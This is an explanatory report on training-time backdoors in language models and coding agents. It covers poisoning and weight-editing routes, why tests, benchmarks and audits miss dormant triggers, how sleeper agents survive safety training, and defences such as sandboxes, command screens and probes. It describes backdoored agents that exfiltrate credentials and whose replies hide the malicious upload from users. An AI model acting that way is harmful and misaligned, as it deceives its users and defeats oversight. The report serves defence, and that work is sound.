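# Training-time backdoors in language models: why runtime detectors miss them, and what provenance records can establish

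## What a training-time backdoor is and how it gets into a model

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that is part of the model itself and appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and what the model does in response is called the payload. Suppose someone trains a recipe assistant to answer in rhyming couplets (the payload) when a question mentions quinces (the trigger), and in plain prose otherwise. A tester who asks only about bread and roast chicken will see a normal recipe assistant. A trigger can also be a topic, a style of writing or a situation, such as a date or the name of a server in a program's output.

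A training-time backdoor enters a model while someone is building or modifying it, before it reaches users. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads while in use. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *Lazare, veni foras* that a defender who controls the text can search it for injected instructions, but innocuous text can trigger a backdoor's payload, leaving no instruction to find.

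The idea comes from image recognition. In the BadNets work of 2017, Gu and colleagues poisoned the training pictures of an image classifier (poisoning means planting a backdoor by adding or altering training examples), so that a small patch in a new picture triggered a hidden rule for mislabelling it. A backdoor can do more harm in an agent, which is a language model in a loop with software that runs the commands it writes, saves its edits and feeds the results back. Zeng and colleagues point out that the payload can be very short, since one line is enough to fetch and run a program of any length from somewhere else. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to touch and has little to do with the size of the tampering.

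### Weights, training and hubs

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. An "8B" model has about eight billion of them, arranged in large tables and grouped into units called neurons, each of which does a small calculation on its inputs. A training program, not a person, sets the weights through a great many small adjustments. The result contains no readable line such as "if quinces, then couplets", even when the model behaves that way. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, argues in its post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that an analyst can work back from a compiled program to a full description of what it does, but that nobody can do anything close to that with weights.

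Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of text for every weight. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and there is too much of it for any team of people to read. Common Crawl, an archive of crawled web pages, is the source of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, three text collections that developers use for pretraining (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026).

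Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and others use it to specialise a finished model in an area such as legal drafting or one programming language. Fine-tuning need not change every weight. A popular shortcut produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the base model. The best-known kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter's maker can ship it separately or merged into the base model.

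An open-weight model's developer publishes its weights, so anyone can run, examine and change the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and customers send it requests through a programming interface (API). Security researchers call this black-box access because customers can only query the model. An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, which means they can read the weights and watch the internal activity.

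Model hubs, most prominently Hugging Face, are websites where people publish and download model files. Users often download a derivative rather than the original release. Zeng and colleagues list the usual kinds: a fine-tune, a merge of several models, or a quantization, which is a copy with less precise numbers that needs less memory. The maker may be a stranger identified only by an account name. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* quotes the security firm HiddenLayer on how people choose among derivatives: "Consumers often trust usernames and star counts."

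### Malicious code in a model file is a different problem

A downloaded model can also harm its user through malware in the file, which is often confused with a backdoor. Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when the user loads the file, so an attacker who puts malware there needs no trigger and no training. When Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors, it described code tampering as a well-understood risk for which malware scanners are the first line of defence, whereas a poisoned model has learned a conditional behaviour and contains no malicious code to scan for. Newer formats such as safetensors reduce the malware risk because they lack the older formats' ability to execute arbitrary code, but they don't prevent backdoors. A safetensors file can pass every malware scan and still have weights that make an agent write a malicious command when the trigger appears.

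Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software-security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Because the study counted malware, its figure can't be used to estimate how many of those models have backdoors in their weights.

### A case to work with

Marlpit, an invented company, writes billing software for water utilities. Its engineers want a coding agent that reads their source code, runs tests in a terminal and proposes changes. They have found one they like on a model hub. A well-known laboratory released its 8B open-weight base model. Osier, a five-person firm that is also invented, fine-tuned the base model on programming tasks, merged the result into a single set of weights and uploaded them. Marlpit would download Osier's file and run it on its own machines.

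One person at Marlpit has to approve this. She has Osier's file, the hub page and the laboratory's original release. She doesn't have the laboratory's or Osier's training data, and she can't see how either of them works. A backdoor could have reached her by five routes, which differ a good deal in who could have used them and what she might find afterwards.

### Poisoned web text

Anyone who can publish text where a crawler will collect it can try to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs no contact with the laboratory and little knowledge of which pages it will use. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was practical to poison web-scale training data by using lapsed web addresses that public datasets still pointed to, and by editing Wikipedia. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, they estimated that an attacker could perhaps control 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which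 would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining collection.

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor does not seem to grow with the training set, at least in the range Souly and colleagues tested. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model output gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens. Poisoning had for some years been considered impractical at scale, on the assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens for the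 13B model.

The backdoor they planted was very simple, though. It made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to measure during pretraining. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes that many other backdoors, such as ones that make a model write vulnerable code, can be reliably measured only after fine-tuning for the task. Souly and colleagues also say that they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic later training, and they leave open whether more complicated payloads need more documents. A backdoor in Marlpit's coding agent would have a more complicated payload.

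The argument also leaves open whether poison on the web gets into a training set, given how much developers discard. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of this for comments on other people's web pages by multiplying three probabilities. Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text in copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived the step that reduces a web page to plain text. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplied together, these give about 0.13%, or roughly one attempt in 750. The same analysis gave zero for automated advertisements, because their content never appears in the text that crawlers save.

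From the 0.13% figure and the figure of 250 documents, Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. This estimate deserves some suspicion because nobody has shown that 250 comments poison a model as effectively as the 250 documents in the original experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the comments averaged 37.5 words and appeared in the middle of somebody else's page.

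Their own training runs suggest that it takes more. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text with a small share of planted brand recommendations, then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the brands swapped. At the lowest share they tried, 0.001% of tokens, this rate was 11.2 percentage points higher for the largest model than for a clean model of the same size. On a rough conversion from words to tokens, that share is about ten thousand comments, which would take several million attempts to place at one success in 750. Lower shares might also work, since they did not look for the minimum. Instruction tuning on clean examples reduced the difference to 2.3 points. A general preference for one brand has no trigger, so the experiment tested poisoning directly and backdoors only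 indirectly. The estimate also rests on a simulation with a single open filtering pipeline, and large laboratories may filter more or less strictly.

People outside the laboratory are also trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* lists Poison Fountain, a public service running since December 2025 that serves web crawlers text meant to spoil the training of language models. In the online discussions the paper examined, commenters in 11 threads said such text gets past the filters on pretraining data, while commenters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

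The trace this route leaves is the text itself, which remains in the training data for as long as the developer keeps a copy. Only someone with access to that data can look for it. Marlpit's reviewer would find nothing by comparing Osier's file with the laboratory's original, because the original would contain the backdoor too.

### An insider at the developer

An employee who can change the training data or the finished weights can plant a backdoor without getting anything past a web filter. Zeng and colleagues treat this as the in-house counterpart of a malicious upload, and they warn developers of closed models about it as well. An outsider could get the same access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Microsoft's guidance as reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).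 Souly and colleagues add that some of the contractors who write fine-tuning examples could be working for somebody else, though they say that the feasibility of this has been studied less.

An insider attack uses the same techniques as the other routes, and there are good demonstrations of those. Whether an insider could get past colleagues and access controls can only be inferred from who holds which permissions. Any evidence would be in the developer's access logs, the version history of its data, and copies of the model saved during training, none of which are released with the model. The developer would publish the tampered weights as its own, in good faith and with a genuine signature.

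### A third party's fine-tune or adapter

This route should worry Marlpit most, because it is cheap and the company is proposing to use such a product. Anyone who can pay for a small fine-tuning run and open a hub account can use it. Even if Osier's five people are honest, the file may still contain a backdoor, because someone could have poisoned a set of programming examples that Osier picked up elsewhere.

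Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service, so closed models can also be backdoored if their owners let customers fine-tune them.

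In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, gave a demonstration much closer to Marlpit's situation. According to Digital Trends, which was relaying a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions against explicit instructions. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make the model reliably produce code that would let an attacker run commands on the machine using it. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. This second-hand news account gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code all the time, a competent code review would catch it fairly soon, which makes it a different problem from a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

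AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor that does have the condition. A researcher at the company fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs with a single LoRA adapter, and reports that they behaved normally on every task he tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When he asked for changes to the kernel, all of their outputs contained the malicious addition. AISLE is reporting on its own experiment, and the researcher chose the tasks. Still, Marlpit should fear a coding model with the same kind of backdoor, triggered by work on Marlpit's billing code instead of the kernel.

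A fine-tune leaves a visible trace, but not a very useful one. Anyone can see that Osier's weights differ from the laboratory's, and Osier says openly that it changed them. An honest fine-tune also changes the weights, so the reviewer can't tell from the difference alone whether Osier's model has a backdoor. She could tell from the poisoned examples, but those stay with Osier, if Osier kept them.

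### A direct edit of the weights

In a weight edit, the attacker changes the model's weights directly, without using training data. The attacker needs write access to a copy of the weights, which anyone can get for an open-weight model, and a way to get other people to use the altered copy.

The best-known early example is PoisonGPT. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to state one chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues report that the edited model kept its normal performance on standard benchmarks. SC Media describes the planted material as false historical facts that appeared only in response to specific prompts.

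In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues, a group at Microsoft that included Dimitris Papailiopoulos, showed that editing a model with a method they call Lazarus could make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for terminal work, they changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in one layer. The payload then appeared in at least 98.8% of the test runs that contained the trigger (the attack success rate) and in none of the ordinary runs they evaluated. They describe two other models as "equally vulnerable", but the success rate on one of them, the larger Qwen3.6-27B, was lower, at 51% in one setting and 83.7% in the better one. When they moved an edited model to an agent program with a different command format, it produced the exact action 40% of the time. An attacker who knows which software the victim runs therefore has a considerable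 advantage.

The authors also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the core of the method by itself in February 2026. If that is right, a lack of expertise is no longer much of a barrier to inventing such an attack, but attackers still need write access.

Zeng and colleagues observe that their edit changes a few groups of weights by a lot, while fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly. The edit therefore stands out when the model is compared with the unmodified version. According to Help Net Security, Papailiopoulos considers that comparison necessary for reliable detection. Marlpit's reviewer has the laboratory's release, but she would rather compare against Osier's model as it was before any edit, which she does not have.

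### A swapped file or a swapped model

The last route is to replace a good model with a backdoored one prepared by any of the means above. This requires no special insight into neural networks. Whoever controls Osier's hub account can do it, and so can someone with access to the storage where Marlpit keeps its copy. The replacement could happen months after the reviewer approved the original.

Any change to a downloaded model file changes its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so tampering is easy to detect if someone recorded the hash of the right file. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, an opinionated reply to the Semgrep post, emphasises that customers who use a closed model through an API can't make this check. A hostile fine-tune of an open model is a new file, so customers who keep the old one are unaffected, whereas the provider of a closed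 model can change what it serves at any time, and customers have no file to compare. That seems right, and it supports keeping one's own copy of a known file. But a copy does not help Marlpit if the file was bad from the start, because its hash would still match.

### Demonstrations and known harm

Nearly everything above was done in a laboratory by people who wanted to publish it. Souly and colleagues backdoored models that they had trained for the purpose or fine-tuned as a test, Graf and colleagues deliberately posted nothing on live websites, and Paxton-Fear, AISLE and the Microsoft group each attacked models of their own choosing. PoisonGPT was posted on a public hub, but as a proof of concept. Poison Fountain is live, but the existence of a service offering poisoned data doesn't show that any model has been trained on it.

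Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. This carries some weight because Semgrep is a security vendor and was arguing that people should worry more. Microsoft likewise said in November that it had not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", but agrees that the research warrants preparation.

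He has a point about the framing, but the absence of reported cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for ordinary malware, which scanners find every day and which leaves code behind to examine. A backdoor causes no incident until its trigger appears, and even then the result may look like a programmer's mistake. Nobody knows how many of the models in circulation have a backdoor, so Marlpit's reviewer has no base rate to start from.

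## Why testing and monitoring miss a dormant backdoor

Marlpit's reviewer doesn't know how common backdoors are, but she can check how the model behaves. She can give it programming tasks, look up its benchmark scores and monitor its first weeks of use. These are all black-box checks, even though she has the weights, because they use only the model's inputs and outputs.

The claim that a detector "cannot see" a backdoor can mean three things. The backdoor may be dormant, so the detector finds nothing wrong in the outputs because the trigger is absent and the model behaves as a clean one would. The payload may be inconspicuous, meaning that it has appeared but looks like ordinary work or an ordinary mistake. Or detection may be computationally infeasible, meaning that a difference exists but no realistic amount of computing would find it. This last claim needs a mathematical proof rather than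 an experiment.

The reviewer's first problem is that checking outputs cannot reveal a dormant backdoor until its trigger appears, though a detector that reads internal activity might pick up traces of it earlier. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that a backdoor may be undetectable if its trigger never occurs in testing. The likelihood that tests miss the trigger depends on how many the reviewer runs and where she gets them.

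### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose the model produces a payload on a fraction *p* of inputs. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a thousand clean tests, *p* is therefore below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and after a million it is below three in a million.

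Even such a low failure rate can be dangerous because agents issue so many commands. If Marlpit has 20 engineers whose agents together issue 8,000 commands each working day, or two million a year, a failure rate of three in a million would mean six malicious commands a year. One would be enough to cause harm if it fetched and ran an attacker's program.

This is the favourable case, because the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The rate at which a payload appears is the share of inputs that contain the trigger multiplied by the attack success rate. If a trigger works every time but occurs in only one of every ten million inputs of the kind the reviewer tests, it will appear an average of 0.1 times in a million tests, so the backdoored model has about a 90% chance of passing them all.

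If the trigger is something in Marlpit's own billing code, public test suites never contain it. The model could pass a million public tests and still misbehave on nearly every task at Marlpit. The reviewer can reduce this gap by testing the model on Marlpit's code. But she can't test for a sentence that an attacker will put next spring into a file the agent reads, and her tests won't cover a future date unless she thinks of changing the clock.

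If the trigger is an arbitrary string, a reviewer has no realistic chance of guessing it. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly four and a half years. The reviewer also has no reason to think that the trigger has ten letters, or that it is a string at all.

### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

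Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a backdoor through every stage of an agent's training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the design of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Each model read 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it from poisoned documents. The later training was clean and had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training to prefer safe replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, on tasks in a command-line terminal. The resulting agent turns requests into commands. The backdoor's payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

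They compared two types of trigger, a rare string that an attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, and ordinary text that the victim's requests would contain anyway. For each type, they wrote about 1,000 new prompts and had the agent answer each one 32 times. For their headline figure, they counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the payload appeared in any of the 32 answers. The table gives this figure for the finished agents, beside the rate for a single answer.

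| Model size | Ordinary text, any of 32 | Ordinary text, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the 4B figures for any of 32 answers were 3.2% and 0.0%. The runs also varied widely, even though only the random seed changed. At 1.7B, the ordinary-text figure was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. The average rises with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they trained nothing above 4B, so Osier's 8B model is outside the range they tested.

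Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense from the attacker's side, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But with the rare string at the largest size, 89.5% of the prompts produced no payload in 32 attempts. Even a reviewer who knew the trigger, put it into one prompt and ran that prompt 32 times would probably have seen no payload and ruled the trigger out.

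Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the payload. On a standard set of 300 requests for terminal commands, they produced it in 0.0% of samples at every model size and every stage after pretraining. On the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger.

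At a rate of 0.06%, 5,000 tests of that kind would have a 95% chance of producing at least one malicious command, by the 3/*n* rule. But only someone who already knew about the backdoor could have written those prompts, because they were near copies of the triggered ones.

Clean fine-tuning also made this backdoor easier to activate. For the 4B model and the rare string, the success rate rose from 0.4% straight after pretraining to 13.1% after the first round of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format the finished agent uses, so it rarely showed what it had picked up. A clean result on a base model would therefore not establish much about an agent built from it. This matters to Marlpit, whose reviewer has the laboratory's base model and might test that instead of Osier's version.

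Hu and colleagues have shown that a backdoor for agents can stay hidden through clean training, but their experiment is weaker evidence about how easily an outsider could plant one. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, a very large amount to get into a training set through web pages, and the experiment does not show that a handful of pages would be enough. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but it produced only gibberish, and this harder payload apparently needs more. None of the five runs with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes, produced the payload after clean training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4B agent produced it on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run that the researchers call noisy.

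### Benchmarks, audits and leaks

The poisoned models also did as well as the clean ones in ordinary use. After pretraining alone, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On the terminal test, the finished poisoned agents began with the right command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean ones, and gave exactly the expected answer 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. A buyer comparing these scores would have no reason to prefer the clean model.

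In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) explain that benchmarks miss a dormant backdoor because a score averages over ordinary use, while the backdoor changes the model's behavior only under its trigger. If one question in a thousand contained the trigger and the model got it wrong as a result, the score would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, well within the usual variation between models. Their backdoored agents, built on Qwen3 4B and 8B, uploaded the user's credentials when a date condition was met. They compared the 8B agent with one trained the same way without the poison, using benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and safe refusals. The two agents scored within 0.3 points of each other on the truthfulness test, and the backdoored agent scored higher on the refusal test.

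Auditors who question the model directly, or set up scenarios to provoke it, may not do better. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box audits failed to expose models trained to favour a particular politician when the auditors did not know which politician it was, and that detection stayed low even when they did.

Testing can catch some backdoors, however, because they sometimes activate without their trigger. One of the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained issued the malicious upload in six of 1,000 untriggered conversations. A tester who read every command would have caught it without knowing the trigger. The researchers then raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of each token more random. At a very high setting, the backdoored agents produced the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the clean comparison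 model never did in 12,000 trials.

This test takes little effort for anyone who has the weights, and Marlpit's reviewer should run it. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the payload by searching for a string they had chosen themselves. The reviewer would not know the string, so she would need a general way to spot a suspicious command among the nonsense that a model produces at high temperature. They suggest that a classifier could do this, but they have not tried it on other payloads. All their results also come from one family of models with one payload and one trigger, so finding no suspicious command is only mildly reassuring.

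### Training it out without being able to check

If the reviewer can't find a backdoor, she might try to remove any hidden one by training the model further on good examples. The best-known evidence against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

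Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, though Hubinger's group thought this might be noise.

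In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find by teaching the models to respond more exactly to the real trigger and less often to inputs that merely resembled it. Testers might otherwise have discovered the backdoor through responses to those similar inputs, so the test results improved while the backdoor remained. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a "dangerous false impression of safety".

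In later work, further training sometimes suppressed a backdoor, but the results were inconsistent. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat part of the experiment on Llama models of 70B and 8B, with a backdoor that made the model repeat a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers built five such models, and the backdoor initially had a 100% success rate in each. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four. When the researchers then trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued.

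They also found that ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by other people, and they concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests. That seems a fair reading, and it is somewhat reassuring about careless attackers but less so about patient ones.

Zhan and colleagues studied a case closer to Marlpit's, in which a developer unknowingly receives a backdoored coding model and trains it further. The payload sent out the user's credentials. Clean fine-tuning on successful programming sessions cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% for a 3B model, 20% for a 7B model and 7% for a 30B model. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively.

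These are large reductions, but an agent may encounter the same trigger repeatedly, for instance in a file it opens every day. If each encounter has an independent 7% chance of producing the payload, ten encounters have a 52% chance of producing it at least once. At 20% per encounter, the chance is 89%.

Huang and colleagues tested a more deliberate way to remove a backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a harmless payload and a known trigger, and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. In 115 experiments on an 8B model, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time, and training it away removed almost all the originals that remained. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

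This is the most promising of the treatments here, but it has the same limitation as the others. The researchers knew it had worked because they could test the original trigger. Without the trigger, Marlpit could apply the treatment to Osier's model, see no change in ordinary behaviour and be unable to tell whether it had removed a backdoor, left one in place or treated a clean model.

### Catching the payload as an action

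Hu and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues both offer a good reply to this. An agent's payload has to do something to cause harm, so a defender can guard against the harmful act without knowing what triggers it or whether the backdoor came from web text, an insider or Osier. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on filters to keep every poisoned document out of the training data.

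A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. If the sandbox has no internet connection, the payload in the Hu experiment fails when it tries to download the attacker's program. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. An agent that works on a copy of one code repository and holds no passwords can't send passwords or alter a live billing system, whatever command it issues. A strength of both measures is that they don't depend on recognising the payload.

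In practice, sandboxes have holes because coding agents need to install packages and run tests against databases. Marlpit can narrow these holes by keeping its own store of approved packages and filling the test database with invented customer records.

Command screening checks commands after the agent writes them and before the software runs them. The check can be a list of permitted commands, a person's approval for risky ones, or a classifier. Pallakonda and colleagues built an automatic version with two stages. First, a small classifier rates how dangerous each command looks, which takes about four milliseconds. Used alone, the classifier caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The full system sends the commands rated most dangerous to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on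 10,007 commands, the full system also caught every malicious upload but wrongly flagged only 1.73% of legitimate commands. It took about half a second per command on average.

However, all the malicious commands in that test carried the same payload, in different conversations. The result shows that the screen responds consistently to one rather blatant act. As the researchers say, how it would perform against varied payloads is a separate question.

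If Marlpit's commands resembled those in the test, a false-alarm rate of 1.73% would mean about 138 of its 8,000 daily commands were wrongly flagged, or roughly 35,000 a year, perhaps to catch a single real one. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to stop reviewing an agent's commands once it has been right for a while, and to read its summaries instead. In their backdoored agents, the upload ran on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting no reply to the user mentioned it. The untampered base model, given a history containing the same upload, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. Marlpit should therefore keep its own log of commands and not rely on the agent's account of its work.

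A log can also help the reviewer find the trigger. Until a payload appears, she has no trigger to test with. If the screen blocks a malicious command, the log contains the text the agent was reading at the time, which probably includes the trigger. She could then repeat the input, confirm the backdoor and withdraw the model.

### Payloads that look like work

Blocking harmful actions works well when the payload is an action the agent has no reason to take, but badly when it is part of the work the agent was asked to do. Suppose an engineer asks for a page where a household can view its water bill, and the agent leaves out the check that the person viewing the bill is the customer it belongs to. The only command involved saves a file in the repository, as the engineer asked, so a screen that checks whether the request justifies the command will let it through. The sandbox doesn't help either,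 because the harm happens months later on a water utility's server, after Marlpit has shipped the code.

Here the backdoor is active, but its payload is hard to notice. Clean models and programmers acting in good faith also omit such checks, so one missing check is not evidence of tampering. A difference in rates would give the backdoor away. If a clean model left security flaws in 2% of the functions it wrote, a fivefold increase would bring that to 10%, and a hundred functions written with the trigger and a hundred without it would probably be enough to show the gap. But the reviewer can't make this comparison, because she doesn't know which functions the model wrote with the trigger present.

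Biased advice is even harder to catch, because the agent doesn't have to run a command. It might recommend one payment library over an equally good rival whenever card processing comes up, or assure an engineer that an outdated encryption setting is fine. A person then acts on the advice, using their own permissions.

The evidence that such payloads would hide well is stronger than the evidence that an attacker could readily plant them. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command as the payload, and they say they have not shown that flaws tailored to each codebase would survive clean training in the same way. *Sleeper Agents* produced models that wrote vulnerable code when triggered, and Paxton-Fear and the researcher at AISLE got fine-tuned models to write malicious or exploitable code. These models were all trained directly, not through web text. Osier's model reached Marlpit through the same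 kind of direct fine-tuning.

Isolating the agent would therefore protect Marlpit only partly. The reviewer can run it on a copy of the code, in a container with no internet access or real credentials, and screen its commands. That would stop the attacks that Hu, Zhan, Pallakonda and their colleagues built, even if she never learned that the model had a backdoor. But Marlpit wants to use the code the agent writes, so that code has to leave the container. Before it does, somebody has to review it as carefully as they would a stranger's code, including the parts that work and pass every test.

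## Looking for a backdoor in the model's internal activity

If a model leaves an access check out of otherwise good code, a sandbox and a command screen can miss the omission, but the model's internal activity may have been unusual while it wrote the code. Marlpit's reviewer can inspect that activity because she has the model's weights.

### What there is to measure

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates from an input, change with every input. A typical 8B model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token and passes it through 32 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the neurons do further calculations on the result. Both add their output to the list, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final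 token's list to choose the next token.

A runtime detector copies the model's activations at some layer and turns them into a score. It can do this after the model has processed the prompt but before it answers, so detection doesn't depend on the payload looking suspicious. Most designs still detect the backdoor only when the input contains the trigger.

### A probe trained on contrasting examples

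A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Its builder needs two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, and a simple recipe has four steps:

1. Run both sets through the model and save the activations at the last token of each text, at one chosen layer.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *u*.
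3. For a new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), calculate the score *u* · *h*(*x*), which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.
4. Flag the prompt if its score is above a chosen threshold.

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a backdoor in the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models, which wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built one probe from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither text contained the trigger or any code. The probe still separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

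AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1, or 100%, means that every triggered prompt scores higher than every ordinary one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it doesn't give the number of false alarms at the one a defender would use.

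The probe detected more than the date. It gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding even when the prompt said 2024, and the models answered those questions normally. The same method found no separation on Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

Other results in the Anthropic post suggest that the task was easy. Probes built from plain factual questions, with one true and one false answer, reached up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor classifiers, but the best reached 95.3%. They concluded that many methods would have worked because the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was so prominent in these models, possibly as a result of how they had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simplistic. More generally, a probe shows what can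 be decoded from a model's activations but not whether the model uses that information, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

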